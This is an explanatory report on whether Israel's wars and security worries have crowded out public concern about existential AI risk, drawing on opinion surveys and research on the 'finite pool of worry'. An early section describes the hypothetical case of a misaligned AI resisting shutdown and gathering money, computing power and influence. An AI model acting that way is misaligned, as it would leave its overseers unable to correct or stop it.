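# War, national security and concern about existential AI risk in Israel

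## The crowding-out argument and the wars behind it

Existential AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence causes human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Since 2023, researchers, company heads and some politicians have publicly warned of it. In Israel, whose economy depends heavily on technology, those warnings have had little visible effect on politics or public opinion. One explanation, the crowding-out argument, is that war and security take up the worry, attention or institutional capacity that concern about AI would need. Since October 2023, Israel has fought in Gaza, in Lebanon and twice against Iran.

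### What the warnings are about

Much of the worry concerns loss of control, where AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer correct or stop them. Developers train modern systems on examples and feedback instead of writing their goals line by line, so they cannot be sure that a system has learned to pursue what they meant. A mismatch does little harm while the system is weak. But a system that planned better than people do would, whatever its goal, have grounds to stop people from switching it off, since it achieves nothing when off. It would also have grounds to gather money, computing power and influence, which help with almost any goal. It would not need malice or consciousness to act this way. In a stock illustration, which the activist news site Truthout repeated in mid-2023, someone instructs a powerful AI to "solve climate change", and it exterminates the humans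 who cause the problem.

Loss of control over AI need not end in catastrophe, and AI could contribute to a catastrophe in other ways, for instance by helping someone build a biological weapon. But loss of control is the route to extinction that most divides opinion. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bill Gates and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, signed it. O'Connell (2024), in *The machine does it coldly*, mentions the statement and calls the underlying scenario "palpably absurd". Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* argues more soberly that a rogue superintelligence would run into physical limits, and that researchers would have several chances to intervene before it got that far.

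The danger of losing control of AI is easy to confuse with its other dangers, such as forged images, lost jobs and autonomous weapons. Someone can worry a great deal about all of these and never think about losing control. The distinction matters in Israel, where AI featured in the 2026 election campaign. The Straits Times' *As Israeli election nears, campaign turns ugly* (2026) reported that campaigners used AI-made images to paint their rivals as weak, dangerous or disloyal. Using AI in this way did not in itself make control of the technology a campaign issue.

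### From the judicial crisis to the 2026 election

Israel's run of emergencies began before the wars. In January 2023 the new government of Benjamin Netanyahu set out to curb the power of the courts. Hundreds of thousands of people protested against the plan, which its opponents called the judicial overhaul. Investors were alarmed too, and Israeli technology firms raised $3.7 billion in the first half of the year, 68% less than in the same months of 2022, according to figures reported by Solomon in *As AI rides global wave, troubled Israel risks missing the splash*. The dispute also drew in Yuval Noah Harari, a historian who has written and spoken widely on the dangers of AI. In a television commentary that July, *Historian Yuval Noah Harari warns of dictatorship in Israel*, he accused the government of trying to establish a dictatorship.

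In September 2023, less than three weeks before Israel went to war, Netanyahu nonetheless held a round-table discussion of AI safety with Elon Musk, the MIT professor Max Tegmark and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman (Daniel, 2023, *Benjamin Netanyahu fears AI could ‘cannibalize’ more jobs than it creates*).

On 7 October 2023 militants led by Hamas, the Islamist movement that ruled Gaza, killed 1,200 people in Israel, most of them civilians, and abducted 251 others. ABC News' *What to know after Israel's election results* (2026) gives these figures and calls the day the deadliest in the country's history. Israel called up hundreds of thousands of reservists and invaded Gaza. In one of the wartime polls collected in the Israel Democracy Institute's *Israel at War*, a majority of Jewish respondents thought that the government's focus on the judicial overhaul had critically affected the timing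 of the attack. Many Israelis therefore already believed that a state preoccupied with one issue can miss a danger elsewhere, though the danger they had in mind was Hamas.

Hezbollah, the Iranian-backed movement in Lebanon, began firing on northern Israel the day after the attack. Israel launched a full offensive against it in September 2024, and the two sides agreed a ceasefire that November. A truce in Gaza in early 2025 lasted about two months. In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran, and the two countries exchanged fire for twelve days. A second Gaza ceasefire, in October 2025, was followed by a quieter period of more than four months, which ended when another war with Iran began in late February 2026. Israel, which calls that war Operation Roaring Lion, fought alongside the United States until the ceasefire of 8 April. By then, fighting with Hezbollah had resumed.

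Israelis voted on 27 October 2026, in an election that many saw as a referendum on Netanyahu. His bloc won 53 of the 120 seats in the Knesset, Israel's parliament. The opposition under Gadi Eisenkot, a former military chief of staff, won 48, and Arab-led parties took the remaining 19, so neither camp had a majority. Eisenkot got the first chance to form a government. He had until the night of 6 December to announce one or ask for two more weeks (Lubell, 2026, *Israel's Eisenkot faces deadline in bid to end Netanyahu era*).

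### Who has made the argument

Sam Lehman-Wilzig, a political scientist, makes the crowding-out argument most plainly in *The Real Long-Term Threat to Israel (and Humanity)*. He writes that it makes sense for Israelis to concentrate on the crisis with their neighbours, but that doing so "prevents us from seeing the real existential threat", which is AI. He puts the chance of AI developing a drive and self-interest of its own "close to zero", at least until engineers start building it from biological materials, so his warning is not about loss of control.

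He fears that students who let AI do their work will stop learning to think. He cites an experiment in which people who wrote an essay with AI showed far fewer brain connections than those who wrote unaided, and could recall almost nothing of the text. He argues that the damage could be devastating for a country whose economy depends on brainpower. But he offers no evidence that the conflict is why Israelis fail to notice the problem. He says himself that universities around the world are struggling with it and that students are slow to see it, which suggests causes that have little to do with war.

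Other versions of the argument are about a missed opportunity. One appeared before the war, in Solomon's Times of Israel article from the summer of 2023, with the judicial overhaul as the distraction. "The government needs to stop being distracted," the venture capitalist Michael Eisenberg told her, referring to the overhaul. Another investor, Shlomo Dovrat, complained that his friends in the industry were doing nothing but dealing with the protests. Both feared that Israel would come late to the AI boom.

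After the war began, commentators blamed it instead for drawing attention away from AI. An opinion article in The Jerusalem Post conceded that the fighting "demands immediate attention" but urged Israelis to look beyond it, to AI as a matter of long-term national security. In June 2026 the Ynetnews opinion column *Israel's first AI prime minister* listed the questions that would dominate the coming election, including Gaza, Lebanon, Iran and the drafting of ultra-Orthodox men, and placed AI on a "quieter" agenda beneath them. It called for national laboratories, computing power and energy, pursued as a "wartime national effort". All of these writers say Israel is overlooking a race it might lose, and none argues that war has displaced a fear of losing control over AI.

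The closest thing to direct testimony is a personal account written in November 2023 by Ezra, the chief executive of EA Israel, whose job was to get Israelis to think about distant and global problems. His organisation belongs to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good and counts AI among its main concerns. Ezra had been on reserve duty for about six weeks, with only occasional visits home, and EA Israel's work had "mostly paused". The army had also called up a colleague and a board member, the universities had suspended their semester, expected grants had fallen through, and the group had cancelled its December retreat and a spring conference. Talk of global priorities "seems less relevant during wartime", Ezra wrote, and his own ambition had shrunk to a quiet life with his family.

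This shows war taking staff, money and motivation away from the kind of group that might otherwise have spread concern about AI. But it is one man's account of a few weeks and is not specifically about AI. He later added that he no longer endorsed everything in it. He reported that the group had slowly begun to resume its activities during the war.

One scholar of Israeli AI policy makes a different argument, in which danger has a lasting influence on how the country plans. In this view, Israeli politics focuses on the present and avoids long-term planning. This is partly because believers who think redemption may come at any moment have little reason to map out the future, and partly because of the revolutionary side of Zionism. A constant sense of threat adds to the tendency by making the future intimidating and survival urgent. Israel's lack of a constitution and defined borders fits this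 pattern.

Israel's early record on AI also suggests that living under threat shortens planning horizons. Isaac Ben-Israel, who led the first attempt at a national AI strategy, remarked in 2022 that Israel was "born during a war, which is still not over" and had done very well without a defence strategy. He saw the lack of a fixed plan as an advantage because it kept the country agile. The link between threat and short horizons is an interpretation that nobody has measured, and political deadlock and rivalry between ministries also contributed to the failure of Ben-Israel's proposal. If the interpretation is right, a ceasefire would change little, because habits formed over decades of danger would outlast any one war.

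### Five mechanisms and what each predicts

The claim that war leaves no room for AI risk can mean that war displaces worry, displaces attention, or leads institutions to choose other priorities. All three are crowding out in the strict sense, because war uses up something scarce that concern about AI would need. Two other mechanisms could produce the same indifference without any scarcity. Security reframing changes what people take the danger of AI to be, and economic interest gives them reasons to play it down. These two are alternative explanations to crowding out, though all five mechanisms can operate at once.

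The crowding-out argument rests on the "finite pool of worry", the hypothesis that growing worry about one threat reduces worry about others. If this is right, Israelis' concern about AI should fall as fighting intensifies and rise when it stops. It should also be lowest among the people most affected by the war, such as residents of border towns and the families of reservists. A rise after a ceasefire would not be enough to confirm the argument, because AI kept advancing during the war and concern might have grown anyway.

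People can also stay just as worried about a threat but stop talking about it. This is displaced attention, and it rests on the finite pool of attention hypothesis, which holds that attention to one threat reduces attention to others even if worry about them stays the same. The hypothesis predicts fewer articles, speeches and parliamentary debates about AI in wartime, but little change in answers to a survey question about AI. Surveys and news coverage therefore measure different things here, and a lack of debate about AI in the Knesset is poor evidence that the public isn't worried about it.

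Institutions are also short of staff, money and legislative time. Officials who take AI risk seriously may still put it off to deal with the emergency, and EA Israel's cancelled programme shows the same thing happening outside government. If this shortage is what holds Israel back, work on AI risk would be expected to stop and start with call-ups and budgets, whatever the public feels. A harder test is what the state funds. If money and staff for speeding up AI keep growing through the war while work on its dangers gets nothing, the government has some capacity for AI policy and is choosing how to use it, and the war alone would not explain that choice.

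Security reframing means treating AI mainly as a contest between states or a means of defence, so that falling behind becomes the danger. It predicts more talk of AI in wartime, most of it about a race, whereas displaced attention predicts the opposite. The talk should also continue after the fighting ends, because rivals remain. For example, Hashiloach's *How the Gaza War Will Drive AI Progress* argues that the war's challenges will lead the army to "double down" on AI and so set off a wave of start-ups. Ariel Beery, a Times of Israel blogger, looks beyond AI's economic effects to a new "Sputnik Moment" and an arms race with broad implications for Israel.

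Israel saw AI this way before the war, which at most strengthened the habit. RSIS's *Military Artificial Intelligence and Israel's National Security* (2022), from a research school in Singapore, described an Israel that already regarded technological leadership as a pillar of its security and wanted to be among the world's top five countries in AI. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) describes how such a habit might weaken caution. It argues that appeals to national security change how institutions judge risk, and that military safety standards, which define how much risk is acceptable, can set precedents for civilian systems. The paper deals with the United States, so it does not establish whether anything similar has happened in Israel.

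Economic interest could explain low concern about AI risk even without a war. A country that depends heavily on technology for its income has reason to welcome AI and distrust calls for restraint. In a comment on *Israeli Prime Minister, Musk and Tegmark on AI Safety*, a post on an effective altruism forum about Netanyahu's round table, one reader argued that a small, isolated state with few natural resources and an endless low-level conflict needs high-value industries to survive. The comment shows how closely economic and security motives can be linked. But if economic interest explains the low concern, concern should also have been low before October 2023, which crowding out by war does not predict.

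There are signs that concern about AI's dangers was already low in Israel before the attack. The investors in Solomon's article, speaking months earlier, worried about missing the boom. Truthout's article, from about the same time, called the Israeli discussion of AI "vastly different" from the debate about its dangers elsewhere, and cited a minister's October 2022 declaration that AI needed no legislation. The article is weak evidence, because its author is a harsh critic of Israel and describes the discussion without measuring it.

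Low concern before the war would also fit explanations unrelated to money or war. Many people do not believe the warnings. ISRAEL21c's *AI is humanity’s best hope and worst fear, says top AI policymaker*, an interview with Ziv Katzir, the head of Israel's national AI programme, opens with the question of whether AI could trigger an apocalypse and the answer "Not likely", although Katzir allows that "terrible things" may come of the technology. Such disbelief is common in other countries too, so it could explain something particular to Israel only if it were stronger there.

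Another possible explanation is that the war estranged Israeli researchers from colleagues abroad. In VentureBeat's *AI community fractured over Israel Hamas war* (2023), Israeli researchers described their shock at what those colleagues had posted after 7 October. One of them, named Goldberg, said, "We felt betrayed." Warnings about AI come largely from the same international community, and Israelis who had lost faith in its moral judgement may have become less ready to listen. This is a guess, as nobody in the article draws that connection.

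Israel's recent history offers only rough tests of the crowding-out argument. There was no full-scale war in the months before October 2023, but there was a judicial crisis, and a domestic crisis can take up as much attention as a war. The lull that began in October 2025 was short, and before it ended the Israel Democracy Institute was already asking people whether Israel should join an American attack on Iran. After April 2026 the direct war with Iran had stopped, but an election was approaching and warnings about AI were becoming more prominent. On 10 September, less than seven weeks before the vote, the newspaper Israel Hayom published *Inside the growing fear that AI could wipe out humanity* (Shulman, 2026), which reported a stark warning from inside one of the most safety-focused AI companies. If Israelis became more worried about AI that autumn, either the ceasefire or the news could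 have been the cause. Separating the two would require comparing Israel with countries that heard the same warnings in peacetime.

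## What Israelis say threatens them

If war displaces worry about AI, polls of Israelis should show it. Between early 2025 and July 2026, three research institutes asked Israelis about AI or about the dangers they face. None asked whether people might lose control of AI systems, so the results are only indirect evidence of concern about existential AI risk. The institutes also worded their questions too differently for a comparison of their figures to show a trend.

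### AI among four dangers to humanity

The question closest to existential risk comes from JPPI's *Israeli Society Index* (2026), a regular survey by the Jewish People Policy Institute in Jerusalem. Between 30 April and 4 May 2026, about three weeks after the ceasefire with Iran, the institute asked 749 adults to rate four things that people often regard as dangerous to the future of humanity, from 1 (not a threat at all) to 5 (a very severe threat). Nuclear proliferation was rated 4 or 5 by 84% of respondents, the influence of social media by 56%, global warming by 49% and the development of AI by 38%.

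AI ranked last among the threats, but nearly four in ten Israelis called it a serious danger to humanity's future within weeks of a war. Only 28% gave it a low rating of 1 or 2. The most common rating, chosen by 34%, was the middle of the scale, which could mean moderate worry or no firm opinion. The near-silence about AI risk in Israeli politics is therefore not explained by the public seeing no danger in the technology.

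However, JPPI asked respondents about AI directly, and they could rate it without giving anything up. The answers show that many Israelis will express worry about AI when asked, but not whether they think about it otherwise or would vote on it. The finite pool of attention hypothesis predicts that people in a country at war will voice such worry when prompted but rarely raise it themselves, but a pollster would find the same pattern in any peaceful country where AI is not an election issue.

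The wording also leaves open whether people had loss of control in mind or one of AI's other dangers.

If people have a finite pool of worry, those who gave nuclear weapons a 5 should tend to rate AI lower. Finding that trade-off would be informative because respondents could give all four dangers a 5. JPPI did not report how individuals' answers correlate, but its breakdown by group is a rough substitute. The table gives the percentage in each group who chose 4 or 5.

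| Group | Nuclear proliferation | Social media | Global warming | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Israelis | 84 | 56 | 49 | 38 |
| Jews | 85 | 53 | 43 | 32 |
| Arabs | 80 | 64 | 72 | 57 |
| Right | 85 | 45 | 21 | 26 |
| Centre-right | 85 | 49 | 35 | 34 |
| Centre | 88 | 64 | 56 | 34 |
| Centre-left | 86 | 68 | 82 | 41 |
| Left | 78 | 59 | 88 | 34 |

Worry about AI rises from 26% on the right to 41% on the centre-left, while worry about nuclear weapons barely changes, so the centre-left's greater worry about AI is not explained by less worry about nuclear weapons. The apparent fall to 34% on the left means little, because the published percentages for that group are all close to multiples of 1/32, which suggests that it contained only about 32 people. The political breakdown also seems to cover only Jews, because no more than 15% of any camp gave AI a 5, compared with 19% of all Israelis.

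The share of Israelis who rated global warming serious was 11 percentage points higher than the share who rated AI serious, and the difference is the same among Jews alone. War is a poor explanation for this difference. Both are global dangers that have little to do with Israel's wars, and people rated them in the same survey under the same wartime pressures, so if war pushes such dangers out of people's minds, it should push out both. War could still have lowered both figures.

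Politics explains more of it. Serious concern about the climate runs from 21% on the right to 88% on the left, a far wider range than for AI. On the right, slightly more people worry about AI than about global warming. Israelis hardly divide along political lines over AI. No camp has made the danger of AI its cause, which may help explain why it plays so small a part in Israeli politics.

### Why Arab citizens worry more

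The widest split over AI is between Jews and Arabs, with 32% of Jews and 57% of Arabs rating it a serious danger. JPPI surveyed 547 Jews and 202 Arabs. Arabs were therefore 27% of the sample but are only about a fifth of Israeli adults, so a national figure has to give them less weight. Weighting Jews at 80% and Arabs at 20% gives 37% (0.8 × 32 + 0.2 × 57), one point below the published 38%. Rounding and the institute's own weights, which use voting pattern and religiosity, can explain the difference. On this calculation, Arabs are nearly a third of the Israelis who consider AI a serious danger.

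The 25-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. With random samples of these sizes, the margin of error on the difference would be about 8 points.

Arabs in Israel report feeling less safe than Jews do. The *Israeli Public Threat Perceptions Index* (2026), from the Institute for National Security Studies (INSS) in Tel Aviv, includes a survey from the summer of 2026 in which 51% of Arabs reported a low sense of personal security, compared with 23% of Jews. Arabs were also more likely to call the country's security situation bad, by 45% to 33%. These results count against one possible defense of the crowding-out argument, that Arabs might have more room for other worries because the war weighs more on Jews. That defense could point to conscription, since Israel drafts most young Jews and exempts most Arab citizens.

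INSS suggests that Arabs' bleaker view of national security may reflect conditions inside Arab society, which could make crime as important as war. Even then, if people have a finite pool of worry, fear of crime should use it up just as fear of war does. Arabs felt less safe, so they should have been less worried about AI, yet they were more worried. This is evidence against a finite pool of worry, but it doesn't refute the idea because it compares whole communities in two separate surveys.

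Part of the gap may have nothing to do with AI. Arabs gave more 5s than Jews to every danger, so they may be more willing to choose the end of a scale: 38% against 14% for AI, 44% against 21% for global warming, 46% against 23% for social media, and 68% against 64% for nuclear weapons. The survey method may also contribute, because all the Jewish respondents answered online while about half of the Arabs answered by telephone, and people can answer differently when they speak to an interviewer. But slightly fewer Arabs than Jews chose a 4 or a 5 for nuclear weapons, so a general habit of giving high ratings cannot fully explain the gap.

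Political leaning does not explain the gap either. Arabs are much more worried about AI than Jews in any political camp, although the Jewish left and centre-left are more worried than Arabs about global warming.

Distrust of those who would control the technology is a more promising explanation. In the same JPPI survey, 75% of Jews trusted the army's senior command, compared with 42% of Arabs. People who expect a hostile or indifferent authority to use AI on them have an added reason to fear it. The *World Risk Poll 2021* (2022), which Gallup conducted in 121 countries and territories for Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British safety charity, provides some support for this from before the war. Israel was one of 16 countries where people who had experienced discrimination over their race, nationality, skin colour or sex were at least 10 percentage points more likely than others to say that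 AI would mostly harm people.

The poll's finding for Israel combines Jews and Arabs, and it also includes women who had faced discrimination. If Arab citizens report more discrimination than Jews, as seems likely, some of today's gap probably existed in 2021 and was therefore not caused by the war. However, JPPI asked about danger to humanity, whereas distrust of the state is a reason to fear for oneself or one's community. Respondents may not have distinguished between the two.

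Age should narrow the gap, because Israel's Arab population is younger than its Jewish one and young Israelis are less concerned about AI than older ones. Education and religion might widen it. In the World Risk Poll, people worldwide who called religion important in their daily lives were less hopeful about AI, even at the same level of education. JPPI did not break down its AI answers by education or religion, so we don't know how much of the gap they explain.

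### Enthusiasm during a truce

A year before JPPI's survey, the Pew Research Center in Washington asked a different kind of question about AI. According to its *Topline questionnaire* (2025), interviewers first described AI as designed to learn tasks that humans typically do, such as recognising speech or pictures, and then asked how its increased use in daily life made people feel. Among Israelis, 29% were more excited than concerned, 21% were more concerned than excited, 34% felt both equally, and 16% gave no answer.

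Israel had the largest share of people who were mainly excited about AI among the 25 countries covered in *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025). The median across those countries was 16% for mainly excited and 34% for mainly concerned.

Pew conducted all its Israeli interviews during a ceasefire in Gaza, which matters for the crowding-out argument. Its work outside the United States ran from January to late April 2025, but Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2025) dates the Israeli interviews from 5 February to 11 March, when interviewers questioned 998 adults face to face in Hebrew and Arabic. The truce had begun on 19 January, and Israel resumed large-scale strikes on 18 March. Worthy News' *Israeli Support for Two-State Solution Plummets to Record Low, Pew Survey Finds* also noted that the interviews took place during the ceasefire when it reported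 other results from them.

Israelis were among the least concerned about AI in Pew's survey, even though it took place during a pause in the fighting. If war crowds out worry about AI, some of that worry should return during a pause. The result is only weak evidence against this idea, because the pause was a few weeks old, Hamas still held hostages, and many Israelis expected the war to resume. Pew also has no comparable Israeli figure from a month of heavy fighting, so it is unclear whether concern had already risen.

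Pew's question measures the balance between excitement and concern, so someone with an ordinary amount of excitement and very little worry will count as "more excited than concerned". War could therefore produce Israel's result by reducing worry about AI, without making people more enthusiastic. The many non-answers do not explain the result, because without them more people are still mainly excited (35%) than mainly concerned (25%), with 40% both.

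Younger Israelis are less concerned about AI than older ones. Among those under 35, 46% were mainly excited and 14% mainly concerned, compared with 15% and 29% of those aged 50 and over, who were also less likely to answer. Familiarity with AI is a simpler explanation for this gap than crowding out, although crowding out would also predict it, because the young do the compulsory military service and much of the reserve duty. In Israel, 54% of people under 35 had heard a lot about AI, compared with 19% of those 50 and over, and in many countries the people who had heard most were the most excited. Poushter and colleagues also found the young less concerned than the old in most of the countries they studied, including many at peace.

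Pew also asked how far people trusted various governments to regulate AI effectively. In Israel, 72% had at least some trust in their own country, well above the median of 55%, and 70% trusted the United States. Among Israelis who were mainly excited about AI, 88% trusted Israel to regulate it, but so did 64% of those who were mainly concerned.

This suggests an explanation for low concern that does not depend on war. People who believe their state can keep a technology in check have less reason to fear it. Their trust may be confidence in the country's technical skill. In INSS's summer 2026 survey, only 14% thought the state poorly prepared for a cyberattack and 16% for a large missile attack, while 64% thought it poorly prepared for violent conflict between groups in society. The trust does not seem to be faith in the politicians in office, since JPPI found in May 2026 that only 41% of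 Israelis trusted the government.

Causation could also run the other way, with people who like AI assuming that someone will regulate it well. And Pew's respondents were expressing trust in Israel's ability to regulate the use of AI in daily life, which is a much smaller task than preventing a loss of control.

### Fourteen threats, none of them AI

The INSS surveys are part of a project called "Existential Threats", which concerns threats to Israel's existence rather than humanity's. Yuval Eylon, a reserve brigadier general, leads the project. The institute surveyed 921 adults online in February 2026, before the war with Iran began, and 968 between 28 June and 2 July, nearly three months after the ceasefire. Both surveys listed 14 scenarios, and respondents chose the three they considered most threatening to Israel in the next five years.

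In the summer, an Iranian nuclear weapon and violent conflict between groups in Israeli society tied for first place, with 39% each. A large missile attack followed with 35%, damage to the state's democratic character with 31%, a prolonged war on one front with 27%, and international isolation with 26%. The list continued with the loss of American support, damage to the state's Jewish character, a natural disaster, war with a regional coalition, and a decline in economic productivity caused by demographic change. The last three were cyberattack and foreign influence online (9%), damage to infrastructure and supply chains (9%), and the worsening effects of climate change (5%).

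None of the scenarios mentions AI. The closest is the one about cyberattacks, in which hostile people do the harm rather than AI that people can no longer control.

AI's absence from the list is some evidence that loss of control is not a common worry among the people whom INSS regards as experts on threats to Israel. The researchers drew up the list in a preliminary stage and then validated it against open-ended answers from 147 experts in research, academia, the defence industry and government. If many of those experts had written about AI, the researchers would have had good reason to add it. The evidence is limited, however, because the report gives no tally of the open-ended answers. Experts may have mentioned AI, and the researchers may have filed it under cyberattack or left it out as too rare or too remote for a five-year horizon.

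The omission of AI is not evidence of how worried the public is about it, because respondents could choose only from the list.

Even if INSS had included AI in its list of threats, the result might not have revealed much, as the figures for climate change show. Only 5% of Israelis put climate change among the top three threats in the INSS survey, although 49% had rated global warming a serious threat in JPPI's survey two months earlier. The gap reflects the different questions, not a fall in concern. JPPI asked about threats to humanity, set no time limit and allowed any number of high ratings, whereas INSS asked about threats to Israel in the next five years and allowed three choices. AI could probably have scored just as low with INSS while four in ten Israelis considered it dangerous. Choosing only three of 14 threats forces respondents to leave out others that may worry them, so a low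 rank is not evidence that people have a limited capacity for worry.

The surveys are more useful for comparing opinion before and after the Iran war. If worrying about a war makes people worry less about other things, concern about other matters should have fallen. Two questions outside the list allow a fair test, because respondents did not have to choose between them. The share of Israelis who were fairly or very concerned about external threats was 73% in February and 76% in the summer, and the share who were very concerned rose from 18% to 23%. Concern about tensions inside Israeli society did not fall over the same months. It was 85% in February and 87% in the summer.

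Israelis thus became more worried about enemies abroad without becoming less worried about problems at home. In the summer, 45% of Israelis were very concerned about internal tensions, which troubled more people than external threats did.

The choices from the list changed little either. The share choosing climate change went from 6% to 5%, and natural disaster stayed at 14%. Cyberattack fell from 12% to 9%, a statistically significant drop, even though more people than before thought such an attack likely. The limit of three choices could explain this drop without any displacement of concern, since more people were choosing prolonged war and isolation, and a rise in one scenario has to lower another.

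These comparisons have two weaknesses. Social conflict is close and vivid, and worry about a remote danger like loss of control over AI might fade more easily. INSS also surveyed people before and after the direct war with Iran, not during it, so it would have missed any worry disappearing for six weeks and then returning.

### A baseline from before the war

Finding out whether the war lowered concern about AI would require asking Israelis the same question before and after October 2023. The World Risk Poll, in which Gallup asked about AI in 2019 and 2021, looks like a natural starting point. The 2019 round covered at least 1,000 people in each country (Oxford Commission on AI & Good Governance, 2020). Interviewers described AI as machines or robots that can think and make decisions, and asked whether it would mostly help or mostly harm people in the respondent's country over the next 20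 years. In 2021, 39% of people worldwide said "mostly help" and 28% "mostly harm", while opinion in the Middle East was about evenly divided.

None of the later Israeli surveys described above repeated that question. The poll cannot serve as a baseline for them because it asked whether robots would help or harm the respondent's country by 2041, while the later surveys asked how people felt about AI in daily life or how they rated dangers to humanity.

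*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a study by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, offers a better comparison. It compares answers from 2022 and 2024 in 17 countries, including Israel. The University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* places the first round before the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 and the second between November 2024 and January 2025. The first round therefore came before both the war and the judicial crisis of 2023. Most of the second round's survey period fell before the Gaza truce, so most Israelis in that round probably answered during the war.

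Israelis became more worried about AI despite more than a year of war, and their worry grew about as fast as other people's. Israel's average worry score rose from 2.5 to 3.0, while the average for all 17 countries rose from 2.6 to 3.0. Israelis' rating of the risks of AI rose from 3.2 to 3.5 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.3 to 3.4 overall.

This is the strongest evidence here against the idea that war displaces worry about AI. Israel's rise alone would prove little, because ChatGPT had brought AI into daily life in the meantime and Israeli worry might have risen further in peacetime. But the other 16 countries saw the same change, and most of them had no war. If war had displaced much of the new worry, Israel should have fallen behind them.

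The comparison is still rough. The published scores are rounded to one decimal place, which could hide a small effect of the war. In the later round, people over 65 made up 11% of the Israeli sample instead of the expected 18%, and the data did not cover West Bank settlements. Older Israelis are more concerned, so having too few of them in the sample would tend to make worry look lower than it was.

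Gillespie and colleagues measured worry separately, where Pew asked people to weigh it against excitement, and found Israelis at least as worried as average. But Israelis rated the benefits of AI at 3.6 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.1 in both Britain and the United States. The low share of Israelis who told Pew they were mainly concerned may therefore reflect strong hopes for AI more than an absence of worry. Israelis' rating of current laws and safeguards fell from 4.0 to 3.7 on a seven-point scale, while the average for all 17 countries stayed at 4.0, so the trust that Pew recorded a few weeks later did not come from satisfaction with existing rules.

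Another survey fits the crowding-out argument better. OECD's *More Effective Social Protection for Stronger Economic Growth* summarises Israeli answers from 2024, during the war. Israelis were no more concerned than people in other member countries about most social and economic risks. The one exception was becoming a victim of crime or violence, which worried them more. They were also less likely than average to expect new technology to harm their jobs. A finite pool of worry would produce this pattern of high fear of violence and modest fear of other risks. But the comparison is between countries at one moment, and Israelis may have been just as relaxed about those other risks before the war. Israel's strong technology industry could also explain their confidence about jobs.

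Worry about AI in general rose between 2022 and 2024, but much of it may concern privacy, fraud, false information or work. These surveys give no figure for worry about loss of control, either before or during the war, so they cannot establish a trend.

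## Evidence on whether one fear pushes out another

No survey trend is available for Israel, so the crowding-out argument rests on general evidence for the "finite pool of worry" hypothesis, which researchers have tested mostly on climate change. Like a loss of control over AI, climate change threatens all of humanity and can seem remote to someone whose city is under fire.

### Weber's finite pool of worry

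The psychologist Elke Weber brought the idea of a finite pool of worry into the study of climate change. In *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk* (2006) she drew on a 1991 study by Linville and Fischer, whose findings looked to her "as if people had only so much capacity for worry". Her concern was practical, since campaigners who frightened people about global warming might make them care less about other dangers.

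Her main evidence came from an experiment that she and two colleagues ran with farmers in Argentina. The farmers planned their crops for two imaginary seasons and rated, from 0 to 10, how much they worried about politics, the climate, the cost of supplies and crop prices. For the second season, the researchers gave them a forecast of unfavourable weather. Worry about the climate rose, as expected, but worry about politics fell, even though the political situation had not changed. Farmers who worried more about politics tended to worry less about the climate, with correlations of −0.50 for the first season and −0.47 for the second.

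But the farmers were considering a single decision, and may have used the ratings to show which factor mattered most to it. In a more tentative example from real life, Weber wrote that Americans' growing concern about terrorism after the attacks of 11 September 2001 seemed to have reduced their concern about the environment and civil liberties.

A good test outside the laboratory needs a sudden threat that is largely unrelated to the one it might displace. Researchers must question the same people before and after it arrives, let them rate each threat separately instead of ranking them, and measure attention as well as worry. Even then, a fall in the old worry could have many causes, so researchers also need to check whether it fell most among the people who became most afraid of the new threat.

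### What the pandemic did to other worries

Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, used the sudden threat of COVID-19 to study whether one fear pushes out another among people in the United States, Italy and China. They noted that nobody had yet produced conclusive evidence for this hypothesis. In an early presentation of the project, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (2020), they described about 15,000 survey responses from six cities between December 2019 and August 2020, another 5,000 from a representative American sample in April 2020, 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles.

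*A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* uses survey questions about how worried people were by several threats, and how much they thought about and discussed them. As the COVID-19 pandemic grew, attention to climate change fell but worry about it did not. The supplement gives a breakdown by threat. The figures in the table are the change in people's answers for each one-unit rise in the logarithm of daily cases.

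| Threat | Worry | Thinking about it | Discussing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The economy | +0.06 | +0.06 | +0.07 |
| Jobs | +0.06 | +0.06 | +0.05 |
| Climate change | +0.01 | −0.01 | no clear change |
| Terrorism | no clear change | −0.02 | no clear change |

Attention to the economy and jobs rose because the pandemic was damaging both. Tweets and news articles followed the same pattern, with more about the economy and unemployment and less about climate change and terrorism. So people paid more attention to the dangers that the pandemic made worse and less to unrelated ones.

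By contrast, when a person's worry about COVID-19 increased, their worry about climate change tended to increase too. A correlation between the two worries across people could just mean that some people are anxious about everything, but that can't explain changes within one person. Some respondents saw the two threats as related, but Sisco and colleagues found that this did not fully explain the link.

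The effects in the surveys were small. A thousandfold rise in cases was associated with a drop of about a tenth of a point or less in how much people thought about climate change. In the same regressions, climate worry also fell slightly over the months, independently of the number of cases. If fear of the pandemic reduced other worries gradually, that decline could include some of the effect.

Social media data suggest a much larger loss of attention. Spisak, State and colleagues (2022), in *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change*, counted every link that people in the United States shared on Facebook and found that sharing of climate content fell by 80% in the spring of 2020. It recovered briefly that autumn, during record wildfires. In Britain, Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions*,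 found that the share of tweets containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145% in the year before the pandemic to 0.064% in the six months from March 2020.

Evensen and colleagues also surveyed the same 1,858 British people in April 2019 and June 2020. Answers to three of four questions about the seriousness of climate change did not change significantly. Ratings of its seriousness for "you and your family" fell by 0.1 on a five-point scale. After three months of lockdown, 55% of respondents still considered climate change a bigger threat to the world's future than COVID-19, while 33% said the opposite. Attention to climate change on Twitter had fallen by more than half, but survey respondents were about as worried as before. The Twitter users and survey respondents were different people, however, and climate protests and Australian wildfires between the surveys could have offset some of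 any decline in concern caused by the pandemic.

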